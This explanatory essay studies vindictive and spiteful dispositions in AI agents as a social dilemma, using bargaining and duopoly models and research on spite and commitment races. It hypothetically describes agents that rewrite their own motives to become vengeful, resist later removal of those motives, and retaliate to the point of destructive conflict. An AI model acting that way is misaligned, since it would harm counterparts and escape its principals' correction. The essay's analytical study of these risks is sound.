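# Vindictive dispositions in AI agents as a social dilemma: why each party may adopt them and all may lose

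## What is a vindictive disposition, and why would anyone want one in an AI agent?

A vindictive disposition is a standing motivation to harm those the agent believes have wronged it, even when retaliating does the agent more harm than good. Most people have some of it, and economists, biologists and psychologists have long asked why. The question matters for AI because an AI agent can act for a principal (the developer, user or organisation it represents) whose interests clash with someone else's. A principal may get better terms if the other side expects its agent to take revenge. But if every principal reasons this way, the advantage may cancel out, leaving only a greater chance of destructive fights. Social scientists call it a social dilemma when choices that make sense for each party leave all of them worse off.

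Suppose two companies buy the same component and would save $100,000 by placing one joint order. Each company has an AI purchasing agent, and the two agents must agree on how to split the saving. The first agent makes a single final offer of $90,000 for its own company and $10,000 for the other.

Suppose the second agent is a plain agent, one that retaliates only when retaliation serves its material payoff (what its side actually gains or loses). It accepts the offer because $10,000 is better than nothing. It could have announced beforehand that it would scuttle the order over anything less than half, but the first agent would have had no reason to believe it, because once the offer is made, scuttling the order would cost the second company $10,000 and gain it nothing.

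The second company could do better with a vindictive agent. Such an agent regards any share below half as cheating, and once cheated, it values each dollar the other side loses as highly as a dollar of its own. Wrecking the deal would cost it $10,000 and the other side $90,000, so it would count itself $80,000 ahead. If the first agent knows this, it offers half and the order goes through. The second company ends up with $40,000 more in actual money because its agent was disposed to retaliate, even though it never did.

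In this imaginary case, the strength of the taste an agent needs depends on how much its principal wants to demand. Let *a* be the value the cheated agent puts on each dollar the other side loses, and let *x* be the fraction of the saving the agent is offered. Refusing costs the agent *x* and the other side 1 − *x*, so the agent refuses whenever *a*(1 − *x*) is greater than *x*. For the agent to refuse every offer below some demand *s*, its principal needs *a* to be at least *s*/(1 − *s*). That is 1 for a demand of half, about 2.3 for 70%, and 9 for 90%. The disposition also has to include a standard for what counts as being cheated, and that standard need not be fair.

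### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the underlying idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which distinguishes two kinds of threat. A shop that threatens to match a rival's price cut is describing what it would want to do anyway. A driver who threatens to ram any car that fails to yield has no incentive to do so, before the event or after. But he does have an incentive to bind himself to do it, because if the other driver believes him, the collision never happens. The bluff fails unless he can rearrange or display his incentives to show that he really would go through with it.

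A commitment device makes it credible that an agent will later do something it would then rather not do. In Schelling's example, a house buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. He would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 will not work if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, and the seller knows this.

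A motive can make a threat credible, as the bet does. Schelling noted that a threatener might feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, but he thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful," because a true claim is generally easier to prove than a false one. In his cruder example, a man on the porch who says he will stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

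The seller can undo the bet by paying the third party a small sum to release the buyer. A motive such as anger may not have this weakness, because there is no third party to pay off. For an AI agent, this holds only to the extent that its principal cannot step in. If the second company's manager can overrule its purchasing agent, the first company will call the manager.

The essay became chapter 2 of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a short 1993 note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He returned to the idea in *The Art of Commitment*, where he called it a paradox of deterrence that it does not always help to be, or to be thought, fully rational and in control of oneself.

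Schelling treated the revengeful man as one example among many. Two later economists turned the example into a theory of why people have such feelings. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, built a model in which tastes arise because they bind people to actions that will later look unattractive. His main example was honesty. Where a deal depends on trust, people can benefit from being known to blush when they lie. The same problem of trust arises in a puzzle of Schelling's, retold in Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*. A kidnapper's victim promises not to give him away, but he cannot believe her because she would lose nothing by breaking her word. Schelling suggested that she confess to some terrible crime of her own, so that each could ruin the other. Frank answered that in ordinary life emotions often make promises believable without any confession.

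Frank extended the argument to rage, jealousy, sympathy and love in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). The economist Jack Hirshleifer had made a parallel case in 1987 in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. On this view, natural selection favoured anger because an angry person's threats are credible.

There is some experimental support for a narrower claim, that anger makes a threat more believable. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a test using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of a sum (here one dollar) and a responder either accepts the offer or destroys the whole sum. Before making an offer, each proposer received a written demand and a short video of the responder, played by an actress, showing either an angry or a neutral face. When the demand was for 70%, proposers offered more to the angry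 face than to the neutral one. When it was for 50%, the face made no difference. The abstract of the original paper, *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, reports the same pattern. This fits the theory well, because people often reject offers below half anyway, so a threat to reject less than 50% is believable without anger, while a threat to reject less than 70% needs something to back it up. The experiment did not measure whether angry people carry out their threats, or whether they earn more over a lifetime of bargaining.

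People also respond to threats that standard analysis predicts will have no effect. *Credible Threats* (2025) sets out a theory in which such spoken threats work through beliefs and emotions, sometimes with dramatic effect. So the claim that empty threats fail is safest for negotiators that calculate material payoffs and assume their counterparts do too. How closely AI agents fit that description is an empirical question.

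### Vindictiveness, spite and punishment that pays

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. A generally spiteful agent values others' losses for their own sake, whatever those others have done. Group-specific spite is directed at a particular group. Vengefulness is spite triggered by a perceived wrong, either against the agent itself or against some norm. The word "vindictive" is easily used more loosely, for any agent that retaliates.

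A vindictive disposition differs from a willingness to punish for instrumental reasons. A supplier that cuts off a customer for late payment, so that other customers pay on time, may be acting only for profit. Suppose instead that someone cheats an agent, the two will never deal again, no third party will hear of it, and retaliating would seriously set back the agent's other goals. An agent that punishes only for instrumental reasons lets the matter drop. A vindictive agent still wants to retaliate, though it may decide that its other goals matter more. A generally spiteful agent already wanted to do harm before anyone cheated it.

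By this test, much human revenge is truly vindictive. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Joshua Jackson and two co-authors, which found that people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they attend more to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another. Deterrence may well explain why humans have the motive, but vengeful people seem to think little about it.

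A principal who wants a deterrent might try to build a purchasing agent that punishes only when it gains by punishing. That may be enough in a long relationship, where a reputation for firmness is useful, but not in a single deal, where the other side can work out that the agent would gain nothing by punishing. A vindictive motive is useful to the principal exactly when retaliation would leave the agent materially worse off, and it is dangerous for the same reason if the deterrent fails, because the agent will retaliate anyway. Strategic and vindictive agents are hard to tell apart from outside, since both retaliate in a long relationship. Macé and colleagues, who want AI systems to remain capable of some punishment, list good tests for spite as an open problem.

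### Who might adopt one

Three kinds of adopter could face the choice. The first is a developer, who shapes a model's dispositions in training. A developer might make a model vindictive on purpose, to sell an agent that drives a hard bargain, but training can also produce vindictiveness that nobody intended.

A user can try the same thing more easily by instructing an existing agent to retaliate if the other side behaves badly. Schelling discussed the human version, in which a negotiator gains power by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, provided the opponent can see both the instructions and how hard they are to change. An instruction typed into an AI system normally meets neither condition, because the user can delete it in a moment and the counterpart never sees it. There are ways around this, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020)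 identifies trusted hardware, cryptographic protocols and self-executing "smart" contracts as means of delegating increasingly sophisticated commitments to machines.

The third adopter, an agent that modifies itself, is the most speculative case. An agent with ordinary goals might work out that others would concede more to it if it were vengeful, and rewrite its own motives. Whoever its original goals served then gets the better terms but also suffers the harm from any fight. Macé and colleagues expect agents in general to work to preserve their preferences. That would make an agent reluctant to change its own motives, but it would also make a vengeful motive hard to remove once it was in place.

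### The adoption game

The three cases share a structure, the two-stage adoption game. In the first stage, each party chooses a vindictive or plain disposition for its agent. In the second, the agents meet and act on their dispositions. The parties then collect the material payoffs, which don't include any satisfaction an agent may get from wrecking a deal. To choose well in the first stage, a party has to predict how the second will go for each pair of dispositions.

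Economists have studied a close relative of this game, which they call the indirect evolutionary approach. In those models, agents act on whatever preferences they have, while selection favours the preferences that earn the highest material payoff. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) traces to Schelling and Frank the usual result, which is that preferences that depart from material payoff survive because they induce opponents to behave in ways that benefit their holders. The paper also points out that others must be able to observe these preferences, at least in part, or agents who only pretend to have them will get the same benefit without the losses that come from actually having them. In the adoption game, a party with foresight chooses the disposition instead of leaving it to selection, but the same condition applies. If the first purchasing agent had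 not known the other agent's disposition, it would have offered $10,000 and lost the deal.

Two textbook games describe what can happen when both parties face such a choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one choice is best for each player whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both make it than if neither does. For example, two petrol stations on the same road can each take customers from the other by cutting prices, and each has to cut if the other does. Both therefore cut, and both earn less than if neither had.

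In Chicken, each player wants to be aggressive only if the other is not. Schelling's example is two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather go first, but backing up is much better if the other is certain to drive on.

Dafoe and colleagues give both games payoffs on the same scale, and the two games are nearly identical. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

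| What the players do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First pushes, second holds back | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| First holds back, second pushes | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Both push | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The two games differ only in what a player gets for holding back against one who pushes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from pushing back, so both push. In Chicken it is 0.5, so a player facing one who pushes does better to hold back. Whether the choice of dispositions resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken therefore depends on whether a plain agent does worse or better against a vindictive agent than another vindictive agent would.

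In Chicken, a player who can credibly commit to driving straight wins, because the other player then yields. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dafoe and colleagues note, a player who can credibly promise to cooperate if and only if the other does removes the dilemma. Whether commitment causes trouble therefore depends largely on what the parties commit to and whether they do so at the same time.

Schelling imagined a culture in which any offer sealed with "cross my heart" is absolutely binding. If only some people can swear this oath, they have an advantage over everyone else. If everyone can, the first to speak wins. But if they bargain by letter, both may have sworn to conflicting offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale, although both would have preferred one. A principal who gives its agent a vindictive disposition hopes to gain a similar advantage over those without one.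 Other principals can have the same idea, so we also need to consider what happens when everyone adopts such a disposition.

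## When does adoption that pays each party leave all of them worse off?

A vindictive agent can win its principal better terms from a plain agent, but this creates a social dilemma only if the parties still have reason to adopt the disposition once others have it, and if universal adoption leaves each of them with less than plain agents would have earned. Both conditions depend on how much a vindictive agent can extract, how often two such agents fight, and how much the parties lose in a fight.

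### Ten units to share

Suppose two agents have ten units of value to share. This example is original and its numbers are illustrative. Two plain agents take 5 each. A vindictive agent gets 7 from a plain one, which keeps 3. Two vindictive agents fight with probability *q*, the fight risk, and otherwise split the ten units evenly. A fight destroys all ten units and each agent loses another 4, so each can expect (1 − *q*) × 5 + *q* × (−4) = 5 − 9*q*. The example takes the fight risk as given and leaves open why two agents would fight when both could do better by settling.

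| A party's own agent | Other agent is plain | Other agent is vindictive |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 3 |
| Vindictive | 7 | 5 − 9*q* |

If the other agent is plain, a party does better with a vindictive one, because 7 is more than 5. If the other agent is vindictive, a party does better with a vindictive one only when 5 − 9*q* is greater than 3, so *q* must be below 2/9, or about 22%.

Below that threshold the parties are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With a fight risk of 10%, both adopt and each expects 4.1, although each would have had 5 if neither had adopted. Neither gains by going back to a plain agent alone, since it would drop from 4.1 to 3.

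When the fight risk is above the threshold, the game is Chicken. At a risk of 40%, two vindictive agents expect only 1.4 each, so a party facing a vindictive agent does better to stay plain and keep 3. If the parties somehow settle which of them will adopt, one gets 7, the other gets 3, and nothing is lost to fighting.

However, the parties may have to choose at the same time, with no means of settling who gives way. Game theorists then look for a mixed equilibrium, in which each party adopts with a probability that makes the other indifferent between adopting and not adopting. If the other party adopts with probability *p*, a plain agent earns 5 − 2*p* on average and a vindictive one earns 7 − (2 + 9*q*)*p*. These are equal when *p* = 2/(9*q*). With a fight risk *q* of 40%, each party adopts 56% of the time and earns 3.89 on average. The same figures describe a large population in which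 parties meet at random and 56% of them have vindictive agents.

| Fight risk between two vindictive agents | Share of parties that adopt | Share of all meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 4.10 |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 3.20 |
| 22.2% (the threshold) | 100% | 22% | 3.00 |
| 40% | 56% | 12% | 3.89 |
| 100% | 22% | 5% | 4.56 |

The parties do worst at the threshold, where the risk of a fight between two vindictive agents is just low enough that everyone still adopts the disposition. When such a fight is certain, most parties avoid the disposition and few meetings end in a fight. These results assume that the parties know the fight risk. If it is really 40% but everyone believes it is 10%, everyone adopts and each earns 1.4, far less than any payoff in the table.

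The threshold of 2/9 is the 2 units a vindictive agent takes from a plain agent beyond an even split, divided by the 9 units each side loses by fighting instead of splitting peacefully. If the vindictive agent could take 9 of the 10 units, everyone would adopt at any fight risk below 4/9. If each side lost 99 units by fighting instead of 9, everyone would adopt only at a fight risk below about 2%. The threshold also falls if installing the disposition reduces the adopter's payoff.

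### Dispositions that come in degrees

So far a party has had only two options, but it might prefer to make its agent slightly vindictive. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in a wide class of games, an agent can earn more by departing slightly from the pursuit of its own material payoff, so competition does not eliminate such departures.

The model by Heifetz and colleagues belongs to the indirect evolutionary approach. Players from large populations meet in pairs, and each maximises its material payoff plus a term for its disposition. A single number gives the strength of that disposition, and it is zero for a player that maximises material payoff alone. The two players reach an equilibrium given both players' preferences. Types that earn more may then spread because they have more descendants or others imitate them. Successful types may also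 take part in a larger share of all dealings, which is probably the interpretation that best fits a market in AI agents.

A slight disposition changes a player's material payoff in two ways. The direct effect comes from the player's own action, which is no longer quite the best one. The indirect effect comes from the other player, who sees the disposition and acts differently because of it. In symbols, the rate at which the payoff changes is

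When two parties each make a small change in their actions, the change in one party's payoff is approximately the sum of two terms. The first is the effect of its own action on its payoff, multiplied by the change in that action. The second is the effect of the other party's action on its payoff, multiplied by the change in the other's action. Adoption leaves both parties worse off when this sum is negative for each of them.

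A player without a disposition has already chosen the action that maximises its payoff, so a small change in that action has almost no effect on the payoff, and the first product is zero. The second product need not be zero, because the other player was maximising its own payoff and not the first player's. If the second product is positive, a little of the disposition raises the first player's payoff, and if it is negative, a little of the opposite disposition does, such as kindness in place of spite.

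The theorem therefore shows that, for almost every combination of a game and a family of dispositions, a player whose opponent lacks the disposition benefits from having some non-zero amount of it. A population under this kind of selection never settles on pure payoff-maximisers. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, and the exceptions include games in which neither player's action affects the other player.

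The proof uses calculus, so it needs strict assumptions. Players must choose from a continuous range, such as a range of prices or effort levels, and their payoffs and dispositions must vary smoothly. The equilibrium must involve no randomising, lie inside the range and have no other equilibrium arbitrarily close to it. The theorem does not cover an agent that can only accept or refuse. With so few options, a slight disposition may change nobody's choice and so have no effect. The ten-unit example is of this kind, and its result has to be worked out case by case.

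The theory also doesn't cover long relationships, because repeated games usually have many equilibria and it can't predict which one a small disposition would lead to. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, used simulations instead. They compared learners that kept a new strategy only if it raised their own payoff with learners that also valued the pair's total payoff and equality between the two. In one game, cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6% of runs, but most pairs did when one learner used the other rule. When learning rules changed slowly compared with strategies, selection routinely favoured the less selfish rule, so a departure from self-interest can spread without being hostile.

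The theorem also assumes that each player sees exactly what the other wants. This assumption matters a great deal, but the result can still hold when observation is imperfect. Heifetz and colleagues worked through an example in which players observe each other's dispositions with some random error, and the dispositions still survived. In a companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) studied overconfidence about the returns to one's own effort and let players see each other's dispositions in only some encounters. By their formula, for a moderate degree of interaction between the players, overconfidence is about half as strong when players see each other's dispositions in half of their encounters as when they see them in all, and it disappears only when they never see them.

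The same formula applies when every encounter is transparent but players spend part of their time on tasks that involve no opponent, where a distorted aim can only do harm. A general-purpose AI agent would spend much of its time on such tasks. The companion paper also considers players who can fake a disposition at some loss to themselves. They exaggerate their disposition, and their true disposition is weaker than it would be if faking were impossible.

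These results show that a party can gain by distorting its agent's aims while others leave theirs undistorted, but not that everyone loses when everyone does this, or even that the profitable distortion is hostile. Heifetz and colleagues give a rule for dispositions that put some weight on the other side's payoff. Spite spreads where one side backs down when the other pushes harder. Goodwill spreads where one side responds in kind to the other, and universal adoption can then help both.

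### Two firms that choose how much to sell

The Cournot duopoly is a standard case in which spite pays. Two firms sell the same product, each decides how much to sell without knowing the other's decision, and the price falls as total sales rise. Suppose the price is 1 minus total sales and production costs nothing. If one firm sells *x* and its rival sells *y*, the first firm's profit is *x*(1 − *x* − *y*). The figures below are original calculations unless a source is named.

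Suppose each firm leaves the decision to an agent that maximises its own firm's profit minus *a* times the rival's profit. A plain agent has *a* = 0, while an agent with *a* = 1 maximises its firm's profit lead over the rival. This models general spite rather than vindictiveness, but the model is easier to solve, and spite also works as a commitment because the rival can foresee the agent's aggression.

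The agent's objective is *x*(1 − *x* − *y*) − *ay*(1 − *x* − *y*). Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives its best output:

*x* = (1 − (1 − *a*)*y*) / 2.

A plain agent cuts its sales by half a unit for each extra unit it expects its rival to sell. A spiteful agent cuts its sales by less, and an agent with *a* = 1 sells 1/2 however much its rival sells.

With two plain agents, each firm sells 1/3 at a price of 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. If one firm has an agent of strength *a* and the other has a plain agent, solving the two equations together gives profits of (1 + *a*)/(3 + *a*)² for the spiteful firm and 1/(3 + *a*)² for the plain one. The spiteful firm's profit is highest at *a* = 1, where it sells 1/2 and earns 1/8, while its rival cuts its sales to 1/4 and earns 1/16. The spiteful firm earns more than it would with a plain agent because its agent sells more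 than a profit-maximizing agent would, and the rival responds by selling less.

A small amount of spite illustrates the theorem. With *a* = 0.1, the spiteful firm raises its sales from 0.333 to 0.355. This would reduce its profit by about 0.4% if the rival did not react. But the rival cuts its sales from 0.333 to 0.323, which adds about 3.4% to the spiteful firm's profit. If *a* is ten times smaller, the gain is about ten times smaller and the loss is nearly a hundred times smaller.

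Now let both principals choose. Suppose the rival's agent has strength *r*. Substituting its response into the first firm's profit gives *x*(1 − (1 + *r*)*x*)/2, which is highest when *x* = 1/(2(1 + *r*)). To get its agent to sell that amount, the firm must choose

*a* = (1 − *r*) / (1 + 3*r*).

If both firms choose the same strength, then *a* = *r* and the equation becomes 3*a*² + 2*a* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is 1/3. Each firm then sells 3/8 at a price of 1/4 and earns 3/32, or about 0.094, which is 16% less than each would have earned if both had used plain agents.

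When the products are identical, unequal pairs of strengths are stable as well as the equal one, including 1/2 and 1/5, or 1 and 0. The price is 1/4 in every case, and the two firms together always earn less than they would with plain agents. But in the most lopsided pairs, the more spiteful firm earns more than it would with plain agents, and only its rival loses.

The complication disappears if the products differ even slightly. Heifetz and colleagues use *b* for how strongly one firm's sales lower the other's price. They prove that, for positive *b* below 2/5, any starting population that includes every type in their range ends up with a spite of *b*/(2 + *b*). Earlier work had shown that, for any positive *b* below 1, a population already at this level resists newcomers. When the products are identical, *b* is 1 and the formula gives 1/3.

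Whether the parties face a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken depends on how strong a dose is on offer:

| Strength of spite in each agent | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1/3 and 0 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the only options are spite strengths of 0 and 1/3, the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A firm facing a spiteful rival earns 0.094 by matching it and 0.090 by staying at 0. If the only options are 0 and 1, the game is Chicken, because two fully spiteful agents sell so much that the price falls to zero. The game changes from one to the other when the higher option is about 0.46. As in the ten-unit example, both sides adopt the less dangerous disposition but may avoid the more dangerous one.

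The two examples differ in who bears the loss. A fight over ten units destroys value. In the duopoly, the lower price transfers money from the firms to customers. When both agents have a spite of 1/3, customers gain about 0.059 and the firms together lose about 0.035, so society as a whole is better off. The duopoly therefore supports the narrower claim that parties can each choose a disposition for good reasons and collectively regret it. It is not evidence that spite between AI agents does general harm.

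### Owners and their managers

Long before AI, companies were appointing agents whose aims differed from their own. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who care only about profit but can pay their managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue. The owners set the contracts first, and the managers then compete, each knowing the other's contract. A manager paid partly on sales acts as if production were cheaper than it is, and so produces more. The rival manager, knowing this, produces less.

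Suppose that the price is 100 minus total output and that each unit costs 50 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns about 278. In Fershtman and Judd's solution, both owners base their manager's pay on a measure that gives 80% weight to profit and 20% to sales. By this report's calculation, an owner who does this alone earns about 311, while the other earns about 178. If both do it, each earns 200. Each owner therefore earns more by rewarding sales, whichever of the two contracts the other uses, but both earn less than if neither had done so, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma.

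Owners who reward their managers for sales lose 28% of their profit, compared with 16% in the duopoly with spite. A reward for sales raises a manager's output without changing how much he cuts it when his rival expands. A spiteful agent cuts its output less, so its rival gains less by expanding. Spite on one side therefore somewhat limits spite on the other, while rewards for sales have no such effect.

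Fershtman and Judd justify assuming that managers know each other's contracts by arguing that contracts last a long time and that rivals would learn about them through repeated dealings. Each owner also wants its own manager's contract to be known. When firms with differentiated products compete on price, owners pay their managers to hold sales back, which encourages rivals to raise their prices too. Owners depart less from rewarding profit alone if the firms' costs are unrelated and the owners don't yet know them when they write the contracts.

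Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, let owners reward managers for their own firm's profit plus some multiple of the rival's, which is the same form of spite as in the duopoly above. When the managers choose quantities, the owners choose exactly the weight that Heifetz and colleagues later derived from selection. This agreement is useful because a developer might choose an agent's disposition deliberately, or customers might drift towards whichever agents earn the most. Both processes lead to dispositions that are best replies to each other, so neither prevents the firms' shared loss.

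### Would simpler agents do better?

All of these models assume that an agent responds to the other side's disposition. Spite can't change the output of a firm that always sells 1/3, whatever it learns about its rival. A firm whose fully spiteful agent sells 1/2 against such a rival earns 1/12, less than the 1/9 it could have earned by selling 1/3. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) built this objection into the theory by letting fixed actions compete with preferences such as altruism and spite.

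They found that no strategy is then the only one that can survive. If everyone takes the action that plain agents would choose in equilibrium, newcomers who reason for themselves and care only about their own payoff do just as well. If everyone has the spiteful preferences that earlier models predicted, newcomers who always take the action those preferences lead to also do just as well. Selection therefore doesn't remove the newcomers in either case.

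An agent that works out its best response to each opponent also needs more computation than one that always does the same thing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in a single game, if this extra computation lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, only the fixed action that plain agents would choose in equilibrium remains stable. In the duopoly, spite would disappear and both firms would go back to selling 1/3 and earning 1/9, which would end the dilemma.

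They reply that agents rarely play only one game. An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a different one for each kind of situation, while an agent with preferences can give others' payoffs the same weight everywhere. In simulations of two games, they penalized each strategy for the number of separate settings it used. When the penalty was high enough, the population converged on agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences. A single fixed action did better when the two games were very similar or when one of them hardly ever came up.

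The mix of games affected which preferences won. In one set of simulations, most games rewarded mild consideration for the other side, but the small share with strongly harmful side effects was enough to make the whole population markedly spiteful. A preference that benefits its holder in a few high-stakes conflicts can thus carry over into dealings where it does no good.

These simulations show that complexity costs can bring spite back, but not that they usually do. Most of the experiments use roughly the lowest cost that would produce this result. The paper acknowledges that this cost may look unrealistically large, but argues that an agent needs to acquire a general decision procedure only once, whereas it must learn each special-purpose rule and repeatedly recognise when to use it. This is plausible for an AI agent that negotiates thousands of dissimilar deals, but less so for one that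 only sells a single product, since its principal could simply give it a fixed rule.

Complexity costs may also help universal spite persist by blocking a strategy that economists call the secret handshake. An agent using this strategy behaves like everyone else towards spiteful agents but cooperates fully with its own kind. Without complexity costs, it would lose nothing against the majority and gain when it met its own kind, so it should spread until the spiteful population is gone. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that recognising its own kind and switching behaviour makes the strategy more complex than a fixed action or a simple preference. They show that, in a single game, the added complexity cost stops it from invading a population of plain agents playing the inefficient equilibrium. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the same holds for spiteful populations across many games.

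The authors suggest that their model may help predict what AI systems learn. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to rewards, resembles selection by payoff. Developers often penalise complexity in training, and some researchers think that neural networks favour simple functions even without such a penalty. Agents that learn together might therefore acquire altruism or spite that nobody chose, to the extent that their training tasks resemble the games in the model.

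## Why do fights become more likely when both sides are vindictive?

A fight destroys value, so two plain agents that know everything relevant about each other should always find a deal that both prefer to fighting. A plain agent can avoid a fight with a vindictive one by giving way. But if both agents are vindictive and neither will give way past some point, there may be no deal that both accept.

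When both sides are vindictive, the smallest shares they will accept can add up to more than there is to divide. Consider the two purchasing agents that had to split a saving of $100,000. The strength of an agent's disposition (the value it puts on each dollar the other side loses) sets its minimum share. By this report's own calculation, two vindictive agents can agree only if their strengths multiplied together do not exceed 1. Two agents of strength 1 each insist on half, so they can just manage to agree. If each principal instead chooses a strength of 2.3 so that its agent can demand 70%, every possible split gives at least one agent less than its minimum, and the order is lost.

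A principal that knew a fight was coming would choose a less vindictive disposition for its agent. But principals may choose without knowing what their agents will face, or may accept some risk of a fight in exchange for a larger share. Agents may also misread each other's signals and retaliate for a wrong that nobody committed.

### Two standards of fairness

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that think about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. They differ slightly on what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

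Both solutions are formal rules for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any deal, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

To see how the rules can clash, suppose the two systems have 20 hours of machine time to share. (This example is original.) The first system gains one unit of value per hour but can use only 10 hours. The second gains half a unit per hour and can use all 20. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their gains, then *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ can be at most 20 and *u*₁ can be at most 10.

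When the two systems use all the time, the product of their gains is *u*₁(20 − *u*₁)/2, which is largest at *u*₁ = 10. The Nash solution therefore gives each system 10 hours, for gains of 10 and 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires equal gains, because the most either system could gain is 10. Each gains 6.67, which takes 6.67 hours for the first system and 13.33 for the second.

If the first system insists on the Nash solution and the second on Kalai-Smorodinsky, they demand 10 hours and 13.33 hours, which together exceed the available time by 3.33 hours. By each system's standard, the other is demanding more than its fair share, although both would gain far more from either solution than from no deal.

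The disagreement comes entirely from the first system's limit of 10 hours. If it could use all 20, both rules would give each system 10 hours. The limit only rules out splits that neither rule would have chosen, so it doesn't change the Nash solution. But it halves the most the first system could get, which weakens that system's claim under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Reasonable people could defend either rule, and better reasoning wouldn't necessarily lead the two systems to the same one.

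Two systems can also use different standards without clashing. If the first used Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second used Nash, they would ask for 6.67 and 10 hours, leaving some time unclaimed. When systems choose their standards before they know whom they will meet, as Kokotajlo's do, whether those standards clash is a matter of chance. A party that already knows its position has reason to pick the standard that favours it, and if both parties do this, their standards clash.

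Retaliation can then make the dispute worse. By its own standard, the first system made a fair request, so it treats being punished for it as a wrong that it should punish in turn. This can happen even when both systems' dispositions are purely defensive and neither wanted an advantage over anyone.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this outcome is likely, and intelligent systems might see the danger and choose more carefully. He worries that they would be under pressure to commit before they had thought enough. The argument also depends on neither side being able to undo its commitments when they meet.

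### A larger share at a higher risk

In many negotiations, pushing harder makes failure more likely but not certain. Rasmusen's unpublished paper *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) models this with two parties who each choose how tough to be. The tougher party gets the larger share if they reach a deal, but toughness on either side makes a deal less likely. Rasmusen assumes both effects and doesn't explain them. In the adoption game, toughness can stand for how vindictive a principal makes its agent.

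The following version is the same as Rasmusen's first example except for the units of toughness. If the parties choose *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first gets a share *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) of a pie of size 1, and the deal breaks down with probability *x*₁ + *x*₂. Both get nothing if it does. The first party's expected payoff is

(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁.

The first party's expected payoff is highest when *x*₁ = √*x*₂ − *x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two parties' levels of toughness. The second party faces the same problem, so the two levels are best replies to each other only when both are 1/4. Half of all deals then fail, and the parties split the rest equally, so each expects 1/4 of the pie. If both had almost no toughness, each could expect almost 1/2.

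The parties don't stay near zero because each could gain so much by being a little tougher than the other. In the model they choose at the same time, but the pull is easier to see if they take turns adjusting:

| Toughness of first and second party | Chance of breakdown | First party expects | Second party expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.09 and 0.01 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
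| 0.09 and 0.21 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 and 0.21 | 46% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to push further. Rasmusen proves that, under fairly general assumptions, this makes an equal split the only equilibrium. Toughness on both sides therefore leaves the shares equal and only makes breakdowns more likely.

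The 50% figure depends on the model's assumptions. Suppose the probability of breakdown is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) raised to some power *k*. When *k* is large, mild toughness is almost safe, but the risk rises steeply as toughness increases. In equilibrium, a fraction 1/(*k* + 1) of deals fail, which is 33% when *k* is 2 and 17% when *k* is 5. Rasmusen notes that other assumptions push the rate towards 100%. The model gives a reason to expect more breakdowns when both sides are tough, but no estimate of how many.

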